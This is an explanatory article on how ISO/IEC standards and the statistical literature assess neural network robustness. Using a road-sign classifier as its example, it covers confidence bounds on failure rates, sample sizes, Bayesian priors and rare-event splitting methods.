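# Statistical and empirical methods for assessing neural network robustness in standards

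## What is tested, and which documents say how

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical weights that an algorithm has adjusted on example data. Robustness testing checks whether the program keeps working when its inputs change, for example when a photograph gets darker or somebody tampers with the data. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a series of documents on how to do this, numbered 24029. Their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, writes the series. Part 1 surveys the methods, Part 2 covers mathematical proof, and Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in mid-2026.

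### A network that reads speed-limit signs

Take a car with a camera behind the windscreen. Software cuts each speed-limit sign out of the picture and passes the cut-out to a neural network, which returns one label from a fixed list: 30, 50, 80 and so on. A network that sorts inputs into labels like this is a classifier. The introduction to Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), treats an image classifier as an ordinary mathematical function. It takes the brightness values of the pixels, computes a probability for every label on the list, and returns the label with the highest one. If pₖ(x) stands for the probability that the network gives to label k on image x, the output is

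f(x) = the label k for which pₖ(x) is largest.

Some label always comes out on top, so the function returns a speed limit even for a picture of a hedge.

The carmaker's only condition in this example is that the network must fail on at most 1% of inputs. Both "fail" and "inputs" still need precise definitions.

On a clean photograph, a network fails if its output is wrong, for example if it returns 50 when the sign shows 80. Once the photograph changes, the tester can compare the new output either with the truth or with the network's output before the change. SC 42 uses the term stability for agreement with the earlier output. The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), defines stability as the ability to produce the same output under specified perturbations, which are defined changes to the input such as noise, blur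 or fog. Stability is convenient to measure because the tester needs no correct labels, but it is of little use on its own, since a network that returns 50 for every picture is perfectly stable.

Testers face a similar choice with failure rates, which they can judge against a fixed limit or by the performance drop, meaning the difference between performance in normal and in altered conditions. Suppose one network fails on 0.4% of clear images and 0.9% of foggy ones. It meets the carmaker's 1% limit in both conditions, although fog more than doubles its failure rate. A second network fails on 3.0% and 3.1%, so it exceeds the limit and fails too often to be used in a car. A tester who looks only at the performance drop will prefer the second network because fog barely affects it.

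"Inputs" is harder to define. By the count in Part 2, an 8-bit colour image with n pixels can take at most 256³ⁿ different forms. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is roughly 10 to the power 7,398, and nearly all of those images look like static. The carmaker cares only about the tiny fraction that show signs as car cameras actually record them. In the standards, a system's domain of use is the range of inputs and conditions in which it is meant to work. A team can describe that domain with attributes such as rain, dusk, dirt and viewing angle, but even a very large test covers only a very small part of it.

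An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly to make the network get it wrong. For the sign reader, this could be a shift of a few brightness steps in certain pixels, too faint for a driver to notice, that makes the network read a 30 as an 80. Fog and sensor noise don't depend on the network's weights, whereas an attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, can use those weights to find the change that does the most damage. A network can therefore read thousands of noisy images correctly even though a slight, well-chosen change to any of them would make it fail. In Part 1 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), SC 42 treated adversarial examples as a symptom of malfunctions built into deep networks and judged the known countermeasures only partly effective. Part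 3 places resistance to such inputs inside the domain of use. On that reading, the carmaker can't dismiss an attacked sign as something the system was never meant to handle.

### The definition and the workflow

Part 1, usually cited as TR 24029-1, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The draft of Part 3 later repeats this definition. According to a note to the definition, the document mainly deals with changes in input data, and the wording is broad so as not to exclude problems such as hardware failure.

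Taken literally, the general definition of robustness can't be tested, because "any circumstances" includes a camera with mud all over the lens. SC 42 therefore has the tester replace the definition with stated goals. Its example of a bad goal is robustness to inputs unlike those in the training data. A network could meet that goal fully or not at all, depending on which of those inputs the tester picks.

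The goals are the first of six steps in the workflow of TR 24029-1, given here with the sign reader filled in.

1. State the robustness goals. The team names what it will test and the metrics it will use, which together form the criteria for the later decision. Here: at most 1% wrong labels in rain, in fog and at dusk.
2. Plan the testing. The team picks methods, data and edge cases and writes a testing protocol. For the contents of that protocol SC 42 refers to the investigation plan used in clinical trials of medical devices.
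3. Conduct the tests, on real roads, in simulation or in some mixture.
4. Analyse the outcome with the metrics from the first step.
5. Interpret the results. A failure rate of 1.2% in fog may point to a weak network, or to a batch of images with wrong labels.
6. Decide whether the network has met the objective. If it hasn't, the team returns to whichever earlier step was deficient.

For the sixth step, SC 42's examples of how to respond to a missed objective are adding goals, modifying or adding metrics, and planning the tests again. All of these change the test. That may be appropriate if the test was faulty, but a team that adjusts its metrics after every failure will eventually pass with the same network. Clinical researchers choose their analysis before the data come in to prevent this problem. Part 3 partly addresses it by requiring organisations to set their thresholds before the assessment.

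### Three families of methods

TR 24029-1 sorts the methods for step two into three families. Statistical methods run the network on datasets, compute a metric and compare it with a target. The carmaker's metric could be the share of 10,000 foggy images that the network misreads. Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. In an example in Part 2, the network correctly labels an image as a car, and the property to prove is that it gives the same label to every rotation of that image by up to 5 degrees. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. For example, test drivers could use the sign reader for a week and report whether its readings were acceptable.

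Statistical and empirical methods, the first and third families, both involve observing the network as it runs, but SC 42 distinguishes them by reproducibility. Statistical methods yield measures that another team can reproduce from the same specified datasets. Empirical methods yield data that a statistician can analyse, but another team may not get the same data because they depend partly on subjective assessment. The committee says assessors usually need both kinds of method for this reason.

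Researchers use "empirical" more broadly than TR 24029-1 does, for anything learned from observation or experiment rather than proof, so a failure rate on a fixed test set and the outcome of an attack are both empirical results. Under the narrower usage of TR 24029-1, a scripted attack on a fixed dataset looks statistical, since anyone can run it again, while a team of people improvising ways to fool the sign reader looks empirical. The committee's own classification is a little odd, because its clause on empirical methods covers benchmarking as well as field trials and a posteriori testing, and a benchmark with a fixed dataset and automatic scoring is about as reproducible as testing gets. Readers who move between the standards and the research literature have to check which sense is meant.

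SC 42 does not present any family of methods as sufficient. In TR 24029-1 it describes the methods as partial indicators that an assessor has to combine, and concedes that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything about performance. According to the introduction to Part 2, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. Formal analysis also has limits. The rotation result above holds for one photograph of one car and does not extend to other photographs in the dataset, and the committee acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble scaling.

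### Four documents, two kinds of text

ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), which is outside the series, covers how to measure a classifier's performance. This matters because a drop in performance means little unless both measurements follow the same procedure. As of mid-2026, ISO's catalogue marks the document for revision and lists a draft successor that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation tasks.

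| Document | Date | Kind of text | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 | 2021 | technical report | survey of all three families |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | 2023 | international standard | formal methods |
| Draft Part 3 | December 2025 | draft international standard | statistical methods |
| TS 4213 | 2022 | technical specification | performance of classifiers |

The third column matters because a technical report provides information but sets no requirements. The scope of TR 24029-1 is a single sentence about providing background, so nobody can comply with it or violate it. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, adopted the report in December 2023, which made it a European technical report but added no obligations.

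In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "can" a possibility. For example, TR 24029-1 describes settling the decision criteria early as part of a typical workflow, but under draft Part 3 the organisation "shall" determine the threshold before the assessment. A carmaker that tested first and picked 1% afterwards could therefore not claim conformity with Part 3. A "shall" binds only those who claim to follow the standard, unless a contract or a law requires compliance, and people are watching European law in particular.

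### The draft of Part 3

According to DIN, the German standards body, the project started on 22 August 2023 and the working group on trustworthiness within SC 42 is responsible for it. The draft is dated 8 December 2025. BSI, the British body, opened an identical version for comment on 2 February 2026, and ELOT, the Greek body, took comments from the same day until 27 March. The international enquiry closed on 28 April, according to Serbia's standards institute.

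There is no confirmation that Part 3 has since been registered as a final draft or published, and no revised text is public. According to ISO's August update on standards in process (ISO, 2026), a draft international standard needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that cast a vote, after which the members hold a confirmation vote on a final draft. In June 2026, ISO's project page still listed Part 3 at "close of voting", one stage short of a final draft. StandICT.eu, a European repository of standards, still listed it as a draft international standard in September, though such repositories can lag. Any requirement cited from the December 2025 version may differ in the published standard.

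The 16-page draft has four substantive clauses. One of them, "Robustness assessment during the life cycle", sets out duties for each stage from inception to retirement. The carmaker would have to specify its robustness objectives and metrics at the start, and later test perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. When engineers move the network to a cheaper chip with lower-precision arithmetic, they should check that it still meets its thresholds. After launch, the carmaker has to keep collecting representative data and retesting at intervals that depend on the risk.

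The clause "Robustness properties measurable using statistical methods" separates conditions inside the domain of use from those outside it. In the drafters' example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany, a bad microphone is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. The drafters count data with a different distribution as out-of-domain, but they discuss distribution shift under the heading for in-domain robustness. Commenters in the enquiry may have caught this inconsistency.

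"Statistical measures of robust behaviour" is the core of the draft. It offers five approaches:

- performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions;
- targeted tests, which count failures under a known perturbation;
- separability metrics, which estimate how small a change can alter the network's decision;
- statistical reliability engineering, which estimates the probability of a failure, including a very rare one;
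- curvature analysis, which looks at the geometry of the network's outputs.

The separability and curvature methods are only for comparing networks with each other. Under the other three, a network counts as robust if the measured figure stays below the threshold. The last clause, "Selection of datasets representative of a robustness dimension", describes three types of test dataset and ends with a subclause on measuring adversarial robustness. That subclause is two sentences long and contains no "shall", so the carmaker could meet every requirement on performance drops without running an attack, unless its own list of perturbations included one.

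Suppose a carmaker tests a sign-reading network on 10,000 photographs of road signs. The network misreads 40 of them, a failure rate of 0.4%, which is well under the limit. A statistician can estimate how far the true rate might be from that figure, provided the photographs are a fair sample of the signs that cars will meet. A road engineer doubts that they are, and wants to see the system driven through a winter. A security researcher attacks the 9,960 images that the network read correctly, and may well get it to misread most of them with changes no driver would notice. All three accept the count of 40 misreadings, but they disagree about what the carmaker may conclude from it, and so about what evidence justifies calling a network robust.

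## The case for failure rates with confidence bounds

The 10,000 photographs are only a sample. Over the years the cars will encounter many millions of signs, and the carmaker needs to know the network's true failure rate, the share of all those signs it would misread. The statistician claims that a fairly small random sample can put an upper limit on that rate, and that computing this limit doesn't require understanding the network's weights.

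The limit doesn't depend on the number of possible images either. A pollster needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one, because the error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size. Tests can't guarantee performance on every possible image, as SC 42 concedes. But the carmaker's condition is about a rate, and a few hundred images can be enough to support it, whatever the camera's resolution.

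### From a count of failures to an upper bound

Suppose a tester draws n images at random from the population of interest, each independently of the others, and runs one fixed network on all of them. (Whether a real sample matches real use is a separate problem.) Every image then has the same probability p of producing a failure, where p is the true failure rate, and the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution:

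P(X = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n images fail.

The tester knows k and wants to learn about p. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The Use of Confidence or Fiducial Limits Illustrated in the Case of the Binomial*, gave what is still the standard exact method. For each candidate value of p, work out the chance of seeing k failures or fewer. That chance shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value p_U at which it has shrunk to 5%:

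P(X ≤ k, if p = p_U) = 0.05

In a spreadsheet, p_U is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

The bound falls below the true failure rate p only when the failure count is so low that a network with rate p would produce that count, or a lower one, less than 5% of the time. Counts that low therefore occur in less than 5% of tests, so the bound is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever the true rate is.

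If the network makes no mistakes at all, only one term of the sum remains:

(1 − p_U)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p_U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p_U ≈ 3/n. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) is largely why physicians know this approximation as the rule of three. A hospital that has given a drug to 300 patients without a serious reaction can claim, with 95% confidence, that the reaction rate is at most 1%, but not that it is zero. The same bound applies to the error rate of a sign reader that gets 300 out of 300 images right.

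### Five failures in 1,000 images

If the sign reader fails on 5 images out of 1,000, the measured rate is 0.5%, half of what the carmaker allows. But a network with a true rate of exactly 1% would have 5 or fewer failures in 6.6% of such tests. That is more than 5%, so the tester can't exclude a true rate of 1%. The upper bound is about 1.05%, just above the carmaker's limit. With 4 failures, the bound would have been 0.91%. For the 40 failures in 10,000 photographs, it is 0.52%, well below the limit.

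The textbook approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured rate and gives an upper bound of 0.87%, which would be a pass. But it is a poor approximation when failures are few, and after a single correct image it puts the upper bound at 0%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) criticises Clopper and Pearson's exact method as wasteful because failures come in whole numbers, so the method usually covers the true rate more often than the intended 95%. One common correction counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives a bound just under 1%. A model with the same five failures therefore passes or fails depending on the method, which is a good reason to specify the method in the test plan along with the limit.

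The 95% is how often the procedure would give a bound at or above the true failure rate over many repeated tests. It is not the probability that this network's true rate is below 1.05%, because calculating that probability requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. It is also not the share of images or journeys that the network will handle correctly.

The guarantee also fails if the carmaker runs many tests and reports only the best result. Suppose it tests ten networks, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on separate sets of 1,000 images. Each network has a 2.9% chance of failing on four images or fewer, so there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the ten will do so. That network's certificate would look identical to one from a carmaker that ran only one test.

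### How many images it takes to pass

The smallest test that can support the 1% limit with 95% confidence has 299 images and allows no failures. It is cheap, but a good network can easily fail it. A network with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A carmaker who is confident in the network is better off paying for a larger test that allows some failures.

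| Failures allowed | Images needed | Chance that a network with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |
| 17 | about 2,550 | 90% |

In every row, a network with a true rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The extra images protect the carmaker by making a good network less likely to fail the test. The tester has to choose a row in advance, because someone who starts with 299 images, sees one failure and then continues to 473 has had two chances to pass.

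These numbers assume independent images, but test images can easily be correlated. If a camera records 20 frames as the car approaches a sign, the network will usually succeed on all of them or fail on all of them. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per sign and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same sign. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. A thousand frames of 50 signs are then equivalent to about 95 independent images, too few to support a 1% limit even with no failures. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC recommends keeping the content of test sets independent of the training set, but the draft has no provision on independence among the test images.

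### What the standards ask for

Under ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a statistical assessment needs suitable test data, a model setting (such as numerical precision), a metric and a method for reaching a decision. To reach that decision, the tester should perform "an appropriate statistical test". ISO/IEC does not specify which test, but the wording suggests that comparing a raw percentage with a limit is not enough.

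Under the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3, a system "shall be considered robust" if its measured failure rate or performance drop is below the threshold. The draft sets no minimum sample size and requires no confidence bound. With a 1% threshold, ten images are enough to pass, because ten images without a failure give a measured rate of 0%. A network that fails on 5% of all inputs passes such a test 60% of the time. Larger samples help, but even with 1,000 images, a network with a true failure rate of 1.2% passes about one time in four.

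The draft does require organisations to justify their datasets and to set thresholds in light of "applicable good practices", a phrase that could cover sampling error. The carmaker can even run the statistician's test within the draft's rule by fixing the sample at 1,000 images and requiring a measured failure rate below 0.5%. The system then passes with at most 4 failures, so the upper bound is at most 0.91%. But a competitor that tests 50 images against a threshold of 1% can also call its result "robust". SC 42 could still add a sample size or a bound before publication.

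SC 42 deals with chance more fully in TS 4213, its specification on measuring classifier performance, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). Under that text, anyone who makes a claim about performance has to account for the test data, including the number and distribution of samples. Evaluators should also report their significance tests, or report that they did none. Draft Part 3 refers to TS 4213 in a sentence with a "shall", but only for the choice of metrics, and does not list it among its normative references.

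Most of the tests in TS 4213 serve to compare models. McNemar's test, for instance, uses only the images on which two classifiers disagree. A tester can also use it to compare one network in two conditions, so it is well suited to performance drops. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 photographs, each in a clear and a foggy version, and misreads 4 clear images and 9 foggy ones. Two of the photographs fail in both versions, so 2 fail only when clear and 7 only in fog. If fog made no difference, each of the 9 photographs that fail in only one version would be equally likely to fail in either. At least 7 of the 9 would then fail in fog 9% of the time, so the increase may be due to chance even though the failure rate more than doubled.

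However, a significance test of this kind can't certify the network, because it checks whether two rates differ, while the carmaker wants to know whether the difference is small enough. With few images, the test can miss even a large drop, so "no significant difference" may just mean that there were too few images. To certify the network, the tester needs an upper bound on the drop or on the failure rate, but the clause on significance tests in TS 4213 doesn't describe an interval for a single failure rate.

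TS 4213 does cover repeated testing. If a tester runs m independent tests, each with false-alarm probability α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, or about 40% for ten tests at 5%. The Bureau of Indian Standards text offers two corrections. The procedure it labels "Bonferroni" is the stepwise refinement that statisticians usually credit to Holm. The planned successor to TS 4213, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), was registered as a draft international standard on 29 May 2026. Its published scope mentions neither significance tests nor intervals, so it is unclear whether the revision will fill the gap.

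### Tests that retrain the network

Confidence intervals appear once in the draft of Part 3, in an example about data. ISO/IEC describes bootstrap resampling, in which a team builds many new datasets by drawing from the original with replacement, retrains the model on each, and looks at how much performance varies. The next example is cross-validation, in which a team splits its data into, say, ten parts, trains a network on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until every part has served as the test set. According to the draft, low variation in performance suggests a robust model.

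Both techniques measure the training procedure rather than the network installed in the car. If A is the training procedure and D is the training data, the carmaker's network is A(D), and the binomial bound applies to its failure rate. Retraining on resampled datasets D₁, D₂ and so on produces other networks, A(D₁), A(D₂), whose average failure rate describes A. If the procedure produces a network with a 0.4% failure rate nine times out of ten and one with a 3% failure rate the tenth time, the average is 0.66%, and a carmaker who looks only at that average may ship the bad network. The leave-one-out variant, which the draft also lists, would require a team with 10,000 images to train 10,000 networks, none of which would be installed.

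SC 42's TS 4213, in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, states that cross-validation does not assess the final model and that extrapolating from it is an approximation "with no guarantee of faithfulness". Draft Part 3 also calls cross-validation a rough estimation and refers readers to TS 4213 for details. Retraining is the right tool for choosing between training methods, or for judging how far to trust a procedure that will produce a new network every few months.

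A tester can also bootstrap a single network with fixed weights by resampling the 1,000 test outcomes. With 5 failures, 95% of the resampled sets have 9 failures or fewer, which suggests an upper limit of 0.9%, lower than the exact 1.05%. After a test with no failures, every resampled set also has none, so the limit would be 0%. For small failure counts, the binomial formula is simpler and safer.

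### Where the sample size runs out

A limit of 1% is undemanding, and tighter limits require many more test images. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 independent images without a single failure to support a limit of one failure in 10,000, and about 3 million to support a limit of one in a million. Even at failure rates well above one in a million, mistakes in the human labels would probably outnumber the network's mistakes.

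Aircraft software engineers met this problem decades ago. A common target for the most critical functions is a failure rate of no more than one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that black-box testing cannot demonstrate such rates. It also examines letting several separately written programs vote, which would avoid the problem only if the programs failed independently. Showing that they do takes about as much testing as demonstrating the failure rate directly. For example, two sign readers that each fail on 1% of signs would both fail on only 0.01% if their failures were independent, but a sign half covered in snow is hard for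 both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no particular view of the failure rate and then sees the system run for t hours without failure, they should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Testing can therefore support claims about periods roughly as long as the test, but much stronger claims need other evidence.

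Bayesians usually answer that the assessor often has information beyond the test results. They describe what is known beforehand as a probability distribution over p, called the prior, and update it with the test results. A beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy. Its two parameters, a and b, act roughly like earlier failures and earlier successes, and after k failures in n images they become a + k and b + n − k. Starting from a flat prior (a = b = 1), 5 failures in 1,000 images give a 93% probability that the true rate is at most 1%. If experience with a previous version justifies a prior of a = 2 and b = 398, the same test gives 98.6%. These probabilities describe one network directly, which a confidence bound can't do. But here the change of prior turned a narrow fail into a clear pass, and the carmaker has a strong incentive to choose a favorable prior.

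Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) tackled that weakness in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, which became the starting point for what its practitioners call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very good value ε. The mathematics then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. For the claim that p is at most 1%, the worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remaining probability just above 1%, where the network is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After n images without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

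θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.99)ⁿ]

Suppose ε is 0.1% and an assessor wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Without a prior, this takes 299 failure-free images. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε needs 83, and one who is 70% sure needs 232. One who is only 50% sure needs 326, more than without a prior, because the worst-case prior puts the other 50% of the probability just above 1%.

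Prior belief reduces the testing needed only modestly when the limits are strict. To claim a failure rate of at most one in a million, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the rate is at most one in ten million still needs about 830,000 failure-free images, instead of 3 million. The 90% also needs justification. For conventional software, assessors might point to design reviews or partial proofs. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is often the record of earlier versions, and it is hard to know how much of that record still applies after retraining.

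## The case for estimating very small failure probabilities

A carmaker will struggle to collect 3 million photographs of road signs, but a computer can make 3 million noisy copies of one photograph and run them through a network within an hour. Nobody has to label the copies, because the sign hasn't changed. In research on probabilistic robustness, the tester takes one input, specifies how it may vary at random, and estimates the probability that the network then fails. Advocates of this approach claim to measure probabilities of one in a billion and far lower.

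The size of a fleet might make it necessary to estimate very small failure probabilities, even though the carmaker's 1% limit doesn't. A million cars that each pass 100 signs a day, and film each sign in 20 frames, send 2 billion frames a day through the network. If sensor noise changes the label on one frame in a million, the network mislabels 2,000 frames a day, compared with two a day at a rate of one in a billion.

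### Failure as a probability

Let x be a photograph, f the network, and δ a random change drawn from a distribution that the tester has chosen. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the robustness of the network at x as

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = f(x) )

where δ stays below a maximum size. The failure probability is p(x) = 1 − PR(x). Zhao's formula compares the new output with the old one, so in SC 42's vocabulary it measures stability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare the new output with the true label instead. The two versions agree on every photograph that the network reads correctly to begin with.

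For a whole population, Zhao averages PR(x) over photographs drawn from the operational profile, the probabilities of different inputs in real use. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) made this step from single inputs to a whole network. A few fragile photographs usually dominate the average. If 99 photographs each have a failure probability of one in a billion and the hundredth has 50%, the average is 0.5%, which plain sampling can easily measure. The special methods below are for single inputs, where the probability can be tiny.

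Formal methods and attacks instead test whether any failing input exists within the permitted range of changes. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) argues that knowing one exists is too little information, because this is true both of a network that fails on half of all noisy copies and of one that fails on a single copy in 10²⁰. Proving that none exists takes a great deal of computation and is usually infeasible for large networks. The paper also argues that a perfectly robust network for recognising objects in front of a car probably can't be trained, yet the manufacturer still has to decide whether its network is safe enough.

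Most applications also tolerate some risk. Zhao points out that safety standards such as IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electronic systems, set acceptable levels of risk according to how critical the system is. On this view, safety assessments are concerned with the probability of failure, while the worst case matters for security, where an attacker is looking for it. Webb and colleagues accept that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failing input may matter more than how common such inputs are.

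### Why plain sampling is too slow

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw N noisy copies and count the failures. The relative standard error of that estimate is

√((1 − p) / (N·p)) ≈ 1 / √(N·p)

To bring the relative standard error down to 10%, N·p has to be 100, which means about 100 failures. If p is 10⁻⁹, that takes 10¹¹ copies. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to test 5 million copies on an image classifier with roughly 2 million parameters. At that speed, testing 10¹¹ copies of a single photograph would take more than two years.

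### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted a technique that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for estimating how many particles get through a barrier. The technique replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. A probability of one in a billion is impractical to estimate directly, but it can be calculated as the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate.

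The technique needs a score that shows how close a noisy copy is to failing. A classifier computes a raw output for each label before it converts these outputs to probabilities, and the score is

s = (highest raw output of any wrong label) − (raw output of the correct label)

A negative score means the network still reads the sign correctly, and a score of zero or more counts as a failure.

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the photograph and compute their scores.
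2. Sort the scores and set a level that the top 10% of the copies reach.
3. Discard the other 9,000 copies. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move the duplicates apart. For each copy, propose a small random change to its noise. Accept the change if the noise stays within the permitted range and the score stays at or above the level, and otherwise leave the copy as it was. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times per copy.
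5. Return to step 2 with the new copies, and stop once the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply the shares of copies that reached each level.

Step 4 is a Markov chain, a random walk in which each move depends only on the current position. The acceptance rule given here is the one for uniform noise, where every permitted change is equally likely. If the walk is long enough, its end points are close to a fresh random sample of all noisy copies that reach the current level. The share in the next round is therefore a conditional probability, and the product in step 6 follows from the ordinary rule for chains of events:

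P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L₈)

For a photograph of an 80 sign, a run with nine levels could look like this (the scores are invented):

| Round | Level | Share of copies that reach it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.1 | 10% | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −6.7 | 10% | 10⁻² |
| 3 | −5.5 | 10% | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −4.4 | 10% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | −3.4 | 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | −2.5 | 10% | 10⁻⁶ |
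| 7 | −1.6 | 10% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | −0.8 | 10% | 10⁻⁸ |
| 9 | 0 | 24% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the ninth round, 2,400 copies already fail, so the level stops at zero and the last share is 24%. Each 10% share has a relative standard error of 3%. If the walks mix perfectly, the combined error over all nine rounds is about 9%. The estimate takes eight refreshes of 10,000 copies with 1,000 moves each, or 80 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 55 billion runs for the same accuracy.

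If the network never fails within the permitted noise, the level keeps rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product drops below a floor and report a probability of zero, which means "below the floor". This result is only an estimate, so it is weaker evidence than a run whose level reaches zero, which produces failing images that anyone can check by feeding them to the network.

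### How well splitting did in tests

Webb and colleagues first checked their answers on a network small enough for formal proof. It has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 test properties, 172 have a counterexample and 328 have none. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed the counterexamples to eight of the 172 and took about 3 minutes per property, compared with about 3 seconds for splitting.

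They then tested image classifiers, the largest with 2 million parameters. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate on that network. Its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. For rarer failures, there was nothing to check splitting against, so the agreement supports the very small estimates only by extrapolation.

A failure probability can give more information than a yes-or-no answer, as a further experiment shows. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier through 100 rounds of training meant to make it withstand shifts of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure probability also fell for shifts of up to 0.2, but for shifts of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 rounds. The formal method used for comparison ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3.

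### A test with a chosen error rate

Webb and colleagues estimate the failure probability but do not bound the chance of passing a bad network. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a hypothesis test with such a bound. The user picks a critical probability p_c and an error rate α. The null hypothesis is that the failure probability is above p_c, and the network passes only if the test rejects it.

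Their version needs only two noisy copies at a time. At each step, the algorithm discards the copy with the lower score and takes that score as the new level. It then creates a replacement above that level by starting from the remaining copy and moving at random a few dozen times. The network fails the test if the level rises above zero, and passes if that hasn't happened after m replacements.

The value of m comes from a theorem about this kind of simulation. With N copies and a true failure probability p, the number of replacements before the level passes zero follows a Poisson distribution with mean N · ln(1/p). With two copies and p = 10⁻¹⁰, the mean is 46, and it is lower for networks that fail more often. Tit and colleagues calculate that m should be 64 for p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 1%, because a network with a failure probability of p_c or higher reaches 64 replacements before the level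 passes zero at most 1% of the time. With 40 moves per replacement, the test needs about 2,600 runs of the network. Plain sampling would need 46 billion runs without a failure to support the same claim. In general, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p_c for the splitting test and with 1/p_c itself for plain sampling.

The 1% figure is exact only if every replacement is an independent draw. In practice the algorithm makes a limited number of moves, so the theorem holds only approximately, with an error that shrinks quickly as the number of moves increases.

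Tit and colleagues tried the test on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. They checked five properties on each network, for a total of 225 cases, and compared the results with those of ERAN, a formal verification tool. The test passed all 107 cases that ERAN proved safe and reached a decision on six that ERAN couldn't settle. It also passed nine of the 112 cases that ERAN had found unsafe, even though the critical probability was 10⁻⁵⁰. Tit and colleagues conclude that the critical probability was still too high, and note that ten repeated runs gave identical decisions. It is also possible that the random walk missed the same failures every time, and repeating the same algorithm can't distinguish between these explanations.

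On handwritten digits, a quick formal method called DeepPoly proved 22% of the images safe at the widest noise setting, while 85% passed the test. The proven share is a lower bound on the share of images with no failures, and the share that passed is roughly an upper bound. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, each test took between 1,000 and 1,600 runs of the network. Of 100 photographs that the MobileNet classifier labeled correctly, 71 passed at the narrowest noise setting and 50 at the widest, with a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵. For the larger ResNet50, 81 and 59 passed.

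### Simpler samplers and a benchmark

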